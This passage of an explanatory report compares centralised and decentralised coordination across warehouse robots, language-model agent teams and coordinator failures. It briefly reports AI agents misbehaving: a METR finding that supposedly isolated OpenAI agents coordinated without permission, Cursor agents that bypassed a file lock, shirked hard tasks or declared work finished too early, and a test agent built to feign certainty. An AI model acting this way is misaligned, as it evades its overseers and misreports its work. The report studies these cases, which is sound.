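| Each robot's history, with a view of the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 metres | 10% |
| The whole floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 metres | 187% |

The robot-by-robot model did best on most measures with about a ninth of the parameters of the image model. The researchers conclude that giving every robot a view of the whole floor uses parameters inefficiently, because a model can work out the overall state from local interactions. The comparison is rough, since the models also differed in size and training data. The robot-by-robot model was trained on about 5 million robot-hours, and the third model in the table on 700,000.

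These prediction results suggest that a robot's surroundings largely determine what it does in the next minute, but the robots in the data were carrying out tasks from a centralised coordinator. The paper does not test whether they would do better or worse if they chose for themselves. It also does not measure the 10% saving in travel time that Amazon expects from DeepFleet, and Amazon's announcement contains no baseline or trial for that figure.

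Even the robot-by-robot model needs a shared rule when it simulates a whole floor. The simulation processes the robots one at a time, and a robot must wait if another has already reserved a square it needs. Ocado's clearances and DMM's collision check serve the same purpose. It is easier to let each robot choose its direction than to let it decide who gets a square.

### When messages get lost

All of these planners assume that messages arrive. Guo et al. tested what happens when messages fail to arrive. They divided 60 simulated agents, such as mobile sensors, into different numbers of groups. In each group, an auctioneer announced tasks, collected bids and assigned the work. With one group, the system is fully centralised, and it becomes more decentralised as the number of groups increases. The agents started with 30 tasks, and another 100 arrived during the run.

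With perfect or fairly good communication, one group completed the most tasks, and every further division made the result worse. As more messages failed, several groups did better than one, but only up to a point. Division helps because messages are more likely to fail over longer distances, so an agent is more likely to reach a nearby auctioneer, but a small group may lack a skill that a task requires.

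An auction is vulnerable to lost messages because it needs at least three in a row: the announcement, the bid and the award. An agent completes the exchange 73% of the time if each message has a 90% chance of arriving, but only 12.5% of the time if each has a 50% chance. Resending messages, as Guo et al.'s agents did, helps but takes time.

The best number of groups depended on how many messages failed, not on the number of agents. At one level of communication quality, the best number rose from three to seven when the researchers doubled the width and length of the area. Five jammers, which block messages near them, raised it only from four to five, even though the share of successful attempts fell from about 80% to less than 1%. The agents still supplied just over 30% of the skills the tasks required.

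A coordinator can also make up for some lost messages. Guo et al. gave each auctioneer stand-ins that bid for agents temporarily out of contact, using their last known status, which improved performance by 10% to 20%. An operator with a reliable network therefore has good reason to centralise, while one that expects interruptions should set up regional coordinators in advance. The exact numbers come from one simulation with a particular model of message loss and would have to be recalculated for any real fleet.

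### Robots with different owners

The robots in all these comparisons share a goal. Even in Guo et al., whose title includes "price of anarchy", the bidders are unselfish and do not shade their bids. The gaps between central and dispersed control therefore measure the value of planning together, not the losses caused by selfishness.

*Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a planner that assigns paths to self-interested agents, such as delivery drones with different owners. Suppose two drones need the same square and one has to wait a step. Waiting costs the first drone's owner $3 and the second's $2, so the second drone should wait. If the planner uses the costs owners report without checking them, the second owner can claim a cost of $10 and have its drone go first.

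Charging each owner for the loss that its drone causes the others, as with a marginal-cost toll, removes the temptation to lie. The first owner pays $2 to go first and avoids a loss of $3. If the second owner lied to get ahead, it would pay $3 to avoid a loss of $2.

The payments ensure that owners cannot gain by lying if the planner always finds the best plan, but finding it takes too long for large fleets. With an approximate planner, owners may gain by lying to steer its search. Friedrich and colleagues solve this by drawing 100 random orders of the drones before looking at any reported costs. For each order, the planner assigns paths to the drones one at a time, so that each drone avoids those before it. It then picks the best of the 100 plans and bases the payments on the same 100. Owners cannot gain by lying because their reports cannot change which plans are on the list.

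In tests with up to 3,000 agents, this method scaled much better than one built on conflict-based search. It also produced more total value than first come, first served, the rule European Union regulation uses to assign drone airspace. Most payments were zero or very small. The size of the gain depends on the costs the researchers chose for the simulated owners. They also assumed that nobody lies about a drone's start or destination. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) also proposes payments that make honest reports the best strategy, in a version of the problem that includes fairness.

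In *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs*, Hanaka, Melissinos and Ono (2026) remove the central planner and let each robot choose its own route. Each robot tries only to minimize the number of other robots it may meet head-on. The price of stability in this game is 1, but the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

One example has three junctions joined in a triangle. Two robots start at each junction, one bound for each of the other two. If all six take the direct route, each side of the triangle carries one robot in each direction, so every robot meets one other. A robot that alone switched to the long way round would meet two, so no robot changes its route. If all six travel clockwise instead, no robot meets another.

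The optimal cost is zero, so the ratio is infinite even though the actual loss is only three meetings. A one-way rule would prevent these meetings without anyone assigning routes. Sharon and colleagues describe path-finding methods that give the rows and columns of a grid fixed directions for the same reason. But the rule makes three of the six robots travel twice as far, which the game doesn't count. It is also hard to design for a large network. Hanaka and colleagues show that even deciding whether routes without head-on meetings exist is NP-complete in general, so whoever sets the directions has to rely on approximations too.

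## Teams of language-model agents with and without an orchestrator

A warehouse robot receives a fully defined task, and anyone can check whether the robot has arrived. A team of language-model agents must also decide how to split the job and whether the finished parts are right. An orchestrator can make both decisions for the team, or the agents can make them among themselves.

### Four layouts

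Suppose several agents have to judge whether a company is a good investment.

In an independent team, each agent studies the company alone and writes a report, never seeing the other agents' work. A program then joins the reports.

In an orchestrated team, the orchestrator divides the question, for example into recent news, official filings and operations. It gives each part to a subagent, waits for the answers, compares them and writes the conclusion. It starts another round if something is missing. The subagents communicate only with the orchestrator.

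In a peer-to-peer team, every agent writes an answer and reads the others', with no agent assigning the work. The agents then challenge one another's answers and revise their own in rounds until they settle on a joint answer.

A mixed team has an orchestrator, but its subagents can also send messages directly to one another.

### One budget, more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these four layouts with a single agent. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks and eight of the models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Each team got the same instructions, tools and total amount of reasoning as a single agent. The study tests whether dividing a fixed amount of reasoning among several agents improves results, not whether a team that uses more reasoning does better.

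The table shows five of the six sets of tasks. The last three columns give the change relative to a single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent succeeds | Independent | Orchestrated | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
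| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Orchestrated teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1% but lowered it on planning from 56.8% to 28.2%. On the sixth set, which consists of command-line tasks, they did 19.2% worse than a single agent. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

The type of task mattered much more than the choice between an orchestrator and peers. In financial analysis, subagents could study news, filings and operations at the same time, while a single agent went through one source after another and covered too little. In the planning tasks, an agent had to craft objects in the game Minecraft in the right order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on a grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrator assigned one subagent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory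 and a third to craft the wall, although the lookup took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up reasoning that the task needed. Across the study, orchestrated teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents averaged 7.2.

Independent teams did badly partly because the program that joined their answers did not compare the answers or take a vote. A test with voting would have been fairer to agents that work alone.

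Kim and colleagues report that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in peer-to-peer teams, 5.1 in mixed teams and 4.4 in orchestrated teams. They estimated these factors from records of the agents' work, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The factors do not count failed tasks, because single agents already failed 53.4% of tasks and a team could not fail 17.2 times as many.

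The study's other error measure does compare failed tasks, dividing a team's failure rate by a single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63% of the tasks on average, a ratio of 1.18. Orchestrated teams failed 53.7%, about the same as single agents. An orchestrator may well save a team wasted effort, but the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 greatly exaggerates its effect on results.

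Teams help less when a single agent is already good, and this finding held up best under the researchers' own statistical checks. They estimated a threshold at a success rate of about 45%, above which adding agents tends to make results worse. However, the strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If the threshold held for newer models, there would be little reason to build teams, since a single agent now solves most tasks of this kind.

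### A team with no main agent

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, tested newer models on longer tasks and found large gains well above that threshold. Their system, DeLM, was developed at Stanford University and has no orchestrator. The agents coordinate through a task queue and a log of findings:

1. The first agent reserves part of the job for itself and lists other parts in the queue.
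2. The other agents claim open tasks. The first claim wins, and no agent can hold two unfinished tasks.
3. An agent that learns something useful adds a short note to the log, such as a fact with its evidence or an approach that failed. It can attach files.
4. The others read the new notes and copy the files they need. Any agent can add tasks to the queue.
5. Nobody can edit an old note. An agent that finds a mistake adds a new note that explains when it occurs.
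6. Each agent submits its own complete solution.

In one run, two of four agents separately began to adjust the same five measurements of an optical device. One noticed that the other had claimed the task, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design. Agents that pick the same task by accident can thus correct the mistake before wasting much time.

The researchers compared DeLM with Codex and Claude Code, the programs through which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models edit files and run commands. Both can also work as orchestrated teams, with a main agent delegating to built-in subagents. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average time per task, over three runs.

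| Tasks and model | One agent | With built-in subagents | DeLM, two agents | DeLM, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7%, 27 min | 71.7%, 20 min | 85.0%, 17 min | 81.7%, 13 min |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7%, 131 min | 80.0%, 139 min | 93.3%, 65 min | 89.2%, 53 min |
| DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3%, 17 min | 90.0%, 16 min | 98.3%, 13 min | 90.0%, 12 min |
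| DeepSWE v1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7%, 50 min | 50.0%, 57 min | 88.3%, 33 min | 90.8%, 32 min |

With two agents, DeLM was more accurate and faster than the built-in subagents in all four settings, and it also cost less. On Terminal-Bench with GPT-6 Astra, for example, a task cost $13.65 with DeLM and $25.80 with subagents. A single agent cost $9.01, so part of DeLM's advantage over one agent may come from spending more. Higher spending doesn't explain the advantage with Claude Opus 5.5, because two DeLM agents cost about the same as a single agent on DeepSWE and 12% less on Terminal-Bench.

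Going from two agents to four saved more time but lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points in three of the four settings. Each agent still submits a complete solution but builds less of it itself, so more can go wrong when it fits the parts together. A defect in one shared part can also spoil several solutions. However, with the weaker Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of shorter software repairs, accuracy rose from 63.7% with two agents to 66.1% with four. Claude Opus 5.5 also did better in larger teams when given two hours to rebuild the document converter pandoc from scratch. A single agent's program passed 30% of the tests, compared with 38% for programs from teams of two and 50% for programs from teams of four.

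The main comparison used only ten tasks per benchmark, so a gain of 13 points is little more than one additional task. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points in one case. Mao and colleagues chose tasks that took Codex at least 10 or 15 minutes, depending on the benchmark, because agents need time to benefit from one another's findings. The results therefore provide little evidence about shorter tasks.

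The orchestrated side was not at its best either. The researchers switched on the built-in subagents by adding one sentence to the instructions. The drop to 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 came largely from runs that ended with no solution or ran out of time, often because Claude Code shuts down subagents after its main agent has waited ten minutes for them. An engineer could fix that time limit without removing the orchestrator. But DeLM with two agents also beat AOrchestra, a research system built around an orchestrator, by 15 to 17 points in every setting. The evidence is good that a team can do long coding tasks without a main agent, but it does not establish that the best possible orchestrator would lose.

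The contrast with Kim and colleagues probably has several causes. Their agents had an average of 4,800 tokens, or a few pages of text, for a whole task, so every message used a noticeable share of the budget. Their peer agents also exchanged answers in fixed rounds, whereas DeLM's agents read the log when they need it.

### Why companies have favoured hierarchy

Most companies that run many agents have put some of them in charge of the others. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

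The team probably also used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, since Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many. On a public test of web research, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance, so much of the 90.2% improvement may come from using more tokens. The comparison was with a single agent, not a team without an orchestrator, so it is stronger evidence for using a team than for giving that team an orchestrator.

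Orchestrators can also delegate too much. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its early agents launched 50 subagents for simple questions. In April 2026 Anthropic still recommended starting with an orchestrator for most uses, but advised teams to switch to a shared store of findings when agents need one another's discoveries as they work. In October 2026 Anthropic added that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent information and tools as it needs them, can improve quality and reduce cost and delay.

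Cursor's experience is the strongest case for hierarchy, because the company tried equal agents first. Each agent recorded what it was doing in a shared file, which it had to lock before editing so that two agents could not claim the same task. Lin writes that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three and spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some failed to release it, and others edited the file without locking it. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected any change based on an outdated version of the file. This worked better, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

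In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how Cursor next put one agent in charge of the plan, had a second carry it out with the help of workers, and had a third judge the result. The whole system then had to wait for the slowest worker. Combining planning and supervision in a single agent overloaded that agent, which stopped delegating or declared the work finished too early. In the final design, a main planner divides the project and hands whole areas to other planners, who can divide them again. Workers take individual tasks, know nothing about the rest of the project, and report back to the planner that requested the work. This system ran hundreds of agents at a time for a week and built most of a web browser.

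Cursor's failed attempt contradicts Mao and colleagues' results less directly than it may seem to. Cursor's agents had to handle the lock themselves, while DeLM's software enforces claims and records which agents are still running. Cursor also used older models, and DeLM was tested with at most four agents. Nobody has shown that a flat team with a log and a queue would still work with hundreds of agents.

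Hierarchy alone did not solve Cursor's coordination problems either. In July 2026 the company had its agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from an 835-page manual. The older and newer versions of its system both had planners and workers. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the older version accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes in two hours in one configuration, while the newer one had fewer than 1,000. After four hours the newer version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the older one passed between 11% and 77%. The newer version eventually passed them all.

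The trouble arose partly because two planners would unknowingly build the same thing in different places. Cursor now has its agents record design decisions in shared documents. If two planners contradict each other, another agent merges the documents, and the code that depends on them changes to match. Cursor kept its hierarchy of agents, but the shared documents are much like DeLM's log.

The SQLite test also bears on where a team needs its best model. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, the job cost $1,339, compared with $5,153 for a similar result with Opus 4.8 in both roles. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better on web research than weak subagents under a strong one. The two results are compatible because Composer 2.5, though cheaper, is not weak; The Decoder puts it on a level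 with GPT-5.5 in benchmarks.

### How the job divides

A team of agents helps most when the parts of a job are independent, as in looking up the board members of different companies. Each subagent needs only its own instructions, and the orchestrator only has to collect the answers. When each step depends on the one before, as in crafting a wall, a single agent is usually better because it already has the information it needs.

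Many large jobs lie in between. On one Terminal-Bench task, a DeLM agent wrote a program that matched records belonging to the same person, and a second agent needed the matches to separate households. The first agent shared its program before it had finished making adjustments, so the second could start with real data. An orchestrator that collects only finished work would have made the second agent wait. An orchestrator could instead pass on early results, but it might lose details.

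Someone also has to divide the job into parts. DeLM leaves this to the agents, which works if they can see what the job requires. In Cursor's flat team, no agent took responsibility for the hard parts, so the company made particular agents responsible for them.

### Who checks the work

Suppose a program has ten parts, each with a 10% chance of a serious error. All ten are right only 35% of the time. If a checker finds and repairs three quarters of the errors, that figure rises to 78%. The more parts a program has, the more its team needs a checker.

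An orchestrator can compare the parts of a team's work. Kim and colleagues found that agents lost track of something established earlier at a rate of 8.3% in orchestrated teams, 11.2% in peer-to-peer teams and 24.1% in independent ones. Peers who read one another's answers achieved most of the improvement without an orchestrator. Agents in mixed teams had more ways to misunderstand one another, and coordination failed at a rate of 12.4% in those teams, compared with 1.8% in orchestrated teams and 3.2% in peer-to-peer ones.

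A single checker can also delay every worker. If it takes a minute to check each piece of work and each worker finishes a piece every half hour, it can keep up with at most 30 workers. Cursor had this problem with an agent that had to approve and combine the work of hundreds of others. The company removed that agent and let workers resolve conflicts themselves, but later assigned conflicts to separate agents because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Cursor also stopped requiring perfect code at every step, since one small error could lead many agents to try to fix it at once. Lin suggests a final round of repairs before release instead.

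In DeLM, each agent checks its own solution against the original task and looks in the log for reported mistakes. Mao and colleagues analysed 720 records of individual agents' work. In 80% of them, the agent later fetched a revised version of a file it had already copied, so corrections spread without an orchestrator. But agents built on the same model may overlook the same error, whether they check as peers or as subordinates. Anthropic warns that even a dedicated checker will approve almost anything if its instructions don't define what counts as correct.

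### Time lost waiting

Suppose four agents have eight tasks, six of which take 10 minutes and two 40 minutes. An orchestrator hands out four tasks, waits for all the results and then hands out the other four. If each batch contains one long task, the job takes 80 minutes, and three of the agents are idle for 30 minutes in each batch. If each agent instead takes the next task from a queue whenever it is free, and the long tasks are fourth and fifth in line, the job takes 50 minutes. A planner who knew the length of every task would start both long tasks first and finish in 40 minutes.

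The 30-minute difference between 80 and 50 comes from working in batches, since an orchestrator that gave each agent a new task as soon as it was free would also finish in 50 minutes. In 2025, however, Anthropic's research system waited for each group of subagents to finish. MSPoweruser's *Anthropic Finally Reveals How It Built Its Multi-Agent Claude Research System* explains that it did so because working without such pauses makes it harder to keep track of results and errors.

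On a Terminal-Bench task that involves building the processor, graphics and sound of an old games console, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents. Four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster. This was one task chosen as an illustration, and the average gains in the table are much smaller.

Removing the orchestrator does not save time unless the agents have another way to coordinate. When Mao and colleagues prevented two DeLM agents from seeing what each other was working on, the agents often duplicated work and took longer than a single agent. With Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, two agents were twice as fast as one when they had this information and 18% slower than one when they didn't. When agents could publish only finished work, or had to message each other instead of using the log, they were about as fast as one agent.

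### A shared queue is still a centre

DeLM is decentralised because its agents make their own decisions, but they all depend on the same queue and log. If the software that runs these failed, it could disrupt the whole team, just as losing an orchestrator could. This software determines which of two competing claims came first, as a collision check determines which robot may enter a square. It does not divide the job, assign the parts or check whether an answer is right.

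The arrangement also relies on the agents sharing a goal. DeLM's agents trust one another's notes, give up a search when another agent has claimed it, and take only tasks they intend to finish. Agents with rival goals could claim tasks to block competitors or post misleading findings, and giving each task to the first agent to claim it would not stop them.

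## What happens when the coordinator fails

An orchestrator or a shared task queue can be a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops the whole system.

### Downtime, spread out or all at once

Suppose 100 agents can do nothing without a coordinator that works 99.9% of the time. The coordinator is down for about 8.8 of the year's 8,760 hours, and all 100 agents stop working during those hours. Now suppose the agents need no coordinator, but each is down for 8.8 hours a year, independently of the others. The total loss is the same, 876 agent-hours, but two or more agents are down together for about 41 hours a year, and ten or more almost never are.

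Agents that fail at different times do little harm if the others can carry on. Taxis that stall one at a time are a nuisance, but they don't block a district as a hundred stalled together can. But if a job needs all 100 agents at once, independent failures are much worse than a failing coordinator. If the coordinator and each agent are down 0.1% of the time, at least one agent is down 9.5% of the time. Agent failures would then stop the job for 834 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for coordinator failures.

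A second coordinator can take over when the first one fails. If each is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of the failures hit both copies, the joint downtime is about 53 minutes a year, 100 times as long. These are common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components at once. A third copy would barely reduce the joint downtime if the same causes stopped that one too, so reducing common-mode failures soon matters more than adding copies.

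### One flight plan and two identical systems

On 28 August 2023, British air traffic control lost both its flight-plan system and the backup within about 20 seconds. The system works out the British part of each flight's route and passes it to the controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how a flight from Los Angeles to Paris caused the failure.

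The software found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it. The system disconnected itself to avoid giving the controllers corrupt data. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

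The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software. NATS, the company that operates the system, said the backup was mainly for hardware failures. The system had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination of circumstances, so its long record of success was weak evidence that the backup could handle an input that stopped the original.

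Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 on a typical busy day. NATS had to restrict departures, and the limit for British airspace fell to 30 flights an hour. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the system down again each time engineers reconnected it. They waited more than four hours to call the manufacturer, which then found the solution in about 30 minutes. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, though it caused no reported safety incidents.

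Britain has two civil control centres, at Swanwick and Prestwick, but both had to restrict flights because they relied on the same flight-plan system. Military flights were largely unaffected, partly because controllers do not use that system for them.

### Robotaxis that all need help at once

Robotaxis make most driving decisions themselves, but a whole fleet may depend on the same remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and left up to 130,000 customers without electricity. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes how robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, froze across the city.

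Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power cut, but the power cut caused a sudden spike in confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

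A service that copes with scattered requests can still fail when many arrive together. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute from cars. If 8 usually arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If a power cut raises the number to 15, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to answer.

The cars could have used more coordination in one respect. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, so somebody may have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

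On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which cites the city's traffic police, says some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step into traffic. The cause was still unclear in early April. A simultaneous stop in one company's fleet suggests a fault in something the cars share, such as software or a network connection.

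Agents can also fail together even when every central system is working. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge over the 2026 Independence Day holiday and blocked traffic.

### Robots that hold back the swarm

A group with no coordinator has no central component to lose, but a single faulty member can still stop the others. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* with ten small robots that move as a group towards an infrared beacon. No robot can tell the beacon's direction by itself. Robots that can see the beacon keep slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others do, and this difference moves the group forward. The group needs at least five working robots to move this way.

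The researchers then deliberately made some robots fail. A robot that loses all power becomes an obstacle, and the others go around it. If only its motors fail, it keeps sending signals that attract the others, so it anchors the group.

| Failure | Average time for the swarm to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 5.5 minutes |
| One robot loses all power | 6.5 minutes |
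| Two robots lose all power | 7.6 minutes |
| One robot loses only its motors | 14.7 minutes |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 21.3 minutes, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Adding more robots does not solve the problem. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that the time a swarm needs to get clear of an anchor grows in proportion to the swarm's size, because larger swarms are wider and move more slowly. A swarm of 40 would need about 59 minutes. If each robot fails once in eight hours on average, between four and five would fail in that time. The swarm can tolerate about four, so its chance of success is about 50%. The estimate is pessimistic because it treats every failure as the worst type, and it extrapolates from experiments with ten robots. It is still good evidence against assuming that a swarm is robust merely because it has no leader.

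Robots that detect their own faults could reduce the damage. If a robot whose motors had failed also switched off its signals, it would become an ordinary obstacle, and the delay should fall from 14.7 minutes towards 6.5. Shutting down is a good rule for one robot among many, but the same rule stopped British flight planning, where no independent system could take over. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes servicing robots before gradual wear disables them. In almost all tests, this worked at least as well as responding to faults.

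### The price of malice

The price of anarchy assumes that agents are selfish, but some may try to do harm. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) examines how much damage such agents do to a group of selfish ones. *The Price of Malice* (Schmid, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer, 2009) calls this damage the price of malice and measures it by comparing the outcome when some agents are malicious with the outcome when all are selfish.

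In one example, the owner of each computer in a network decides whether to install antivirus software. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected neighbour. Suppose seven computers are connected in a row, protection costs $50 and an infection costs $100. Protecting only the middle computer is an equilibrium. Each of the others has a 3 in 7 chance of infection, an expected loss of $43, so its owner would rather take the risk than pay $50. The six unprotected owners lose $257 in total on average.

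If the middle owner only pretends to have protection, the virus reaches every computer and the other six owners lose $600, more than twice what they lose when the middle owner is honest. But if the owners on either side of the middle computer know about the lie, they have a reason to buy protection. The six then lose $214 on average, including the $100 for protection, which is less than when the middle owner was honest. Moscibroda and colleagues likewise found that malicious agents can improve the outcome if the selfish ones are very cautious, because selfish agents buy too little protection when there are no malicious agents.

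Agents without a coordinator may still coordinate with each other. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had done so without permission.

### Faulty members in language-model teams

Two studies of language-model teams seem to disagree about which layout handles faults best. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each team produce subtle errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams with a supervisor, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in chains where each agent hands its work to the next. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead disrupted messages, for example by deleting or changing them. Teams with a supervisor completed 3.2% of the tasks, chains 3.3% and teams with a "flat" layout 53.0%.

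The difference lies in how many sources of information the decision-maker has. The supervisor in Huang and colleagues' teams could compare several agents' answers to the same question, whereas the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' teams had only one worker, so it had no evidence if that worker's message was lost. Zhou and colleagues' "flat" team was a chain with an extra connection from the worker to the final decision-maker, not a team of equals. That connection raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the worker's message to the checker was lost, but by less than one point when the fault occurred before the worker had any evidence to send.

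Neither study tested a faulty supervisor. In Huang and colleagues' teams, the faulty agent was always a subordinate. A faulty supervisor would probably do more damage. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an orchestrator's bad decisions affect all its subagents, which generally cannot see the whole task. This makes it hard for them to notice when the orchestrator has divided the job wrongly.

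A supervisor can also contain its subagents' failures. *LabourCrew* (2026) describes a system of agents that answers questions about labour law. Most of the previously failed runs succeeded when a supervisor kept one agent's failure from stopping the others. Retrying failed steps allowed more runs to succeed, and the system became faster because it wasted less work.

Teams of equals need another way to deal with unreliable members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposed giving more weight to agents that are more confident. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested such a method on teams of seven agents, including two weak ones and a malicious one that always claimed to be certain. When all the agents could read each other's answers, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3%.

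In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores the answers it receives and discards some of those it rates below its own. Accuracy stayed at 69.5%. The test had only 30 questions, but the collapse under the older method was too large to dismiss as chance. The protection requires much more computation, since three rounds among seven agents take 49 calls to a language model, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

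Incomplete messages are hard to guard against because they can look normal. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 76% of the failures caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate warning. Asking for fresh evidence whenever a message fails a check can repair such faults. In one test, this raised a chain's successful runs from 0 of 18 to all 18, and it added no requests to runs without faults. When the same fault also hit the replacement messages, the chain failed every time.

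### Local fallback rules

The harm from a coordinator's failure depends largely on what the agents do next. In the earlier example of Pigou's roads, the average trip took 3 hours when the planner broke down. If the drivers choose their own routes instead, the average is 60 minutes, the same as without a planner. When agents fall back on their own choices in this way, the price of anarchy limits the harm, provided that they settle near an equilibrium.

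The right fallback depends on the system. A warehouse robot that receives no clearance can safely stand still, but a taxi that stops at a junction blocks other traffic. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began updating its cars with more information about regional outages. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should also demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

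Agents need their own information and computing power to follow such rules, and they usually work less efficiently than with a coordinator. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared coding teams of up to five agents. With tasks assigned in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent and failed 4 tests along the way. Teams that divided the work themselves were 0.88 times as fast as a single agent and failed 19, partly because agents overwrote one another's files. However, they lost less time waiting for slow members, a median of 1.42 seconds per round compared with 2.64.

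If an orchestrator fails, it may be better to let one subagent finish the job than to have all of them reorganise, unless they have well-designed shared tools like DeLM's.

### Regional coordinators

Regional coordinators keep most failures local. If ten coordinators each direct a tenth of the agents and fail independently, the average loss is the same as with a single coordinator, but all the agents almost never stop at once. Messages also travel shorter distances, so fewer are lost, as in Guo et al.'s simulations.

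Using several coordinators makes planning across regions worse. Suppose several coordinators share Pigou's roads and each minimises the travel time of its own drivers. Each then counts the delay its drivers cause one another but ignores the delay they cause everyone else.

| Coordinators of equal size | Drivers on the short road | Average trip | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 minutes | 100% |
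| 2 | 67% | 46.7 minutes | 89% |
| 10 | 91% | 55.0 minutes | 33% |

Coordinators that share a goal and exchange plans can avoid this loss, but they then depend on the connections between them. If they all run the same software, one bad input can still stop every region.

### Backups that differ

A backup with different software is less likely to fail for the same reason as the original. If it reduces the share of failures that hit both systems from a tenth to a hundredth, the time both are down falls from 53 minutes a year to about 6. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It said the main obstacle to doing the same for flight plans was the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second program.

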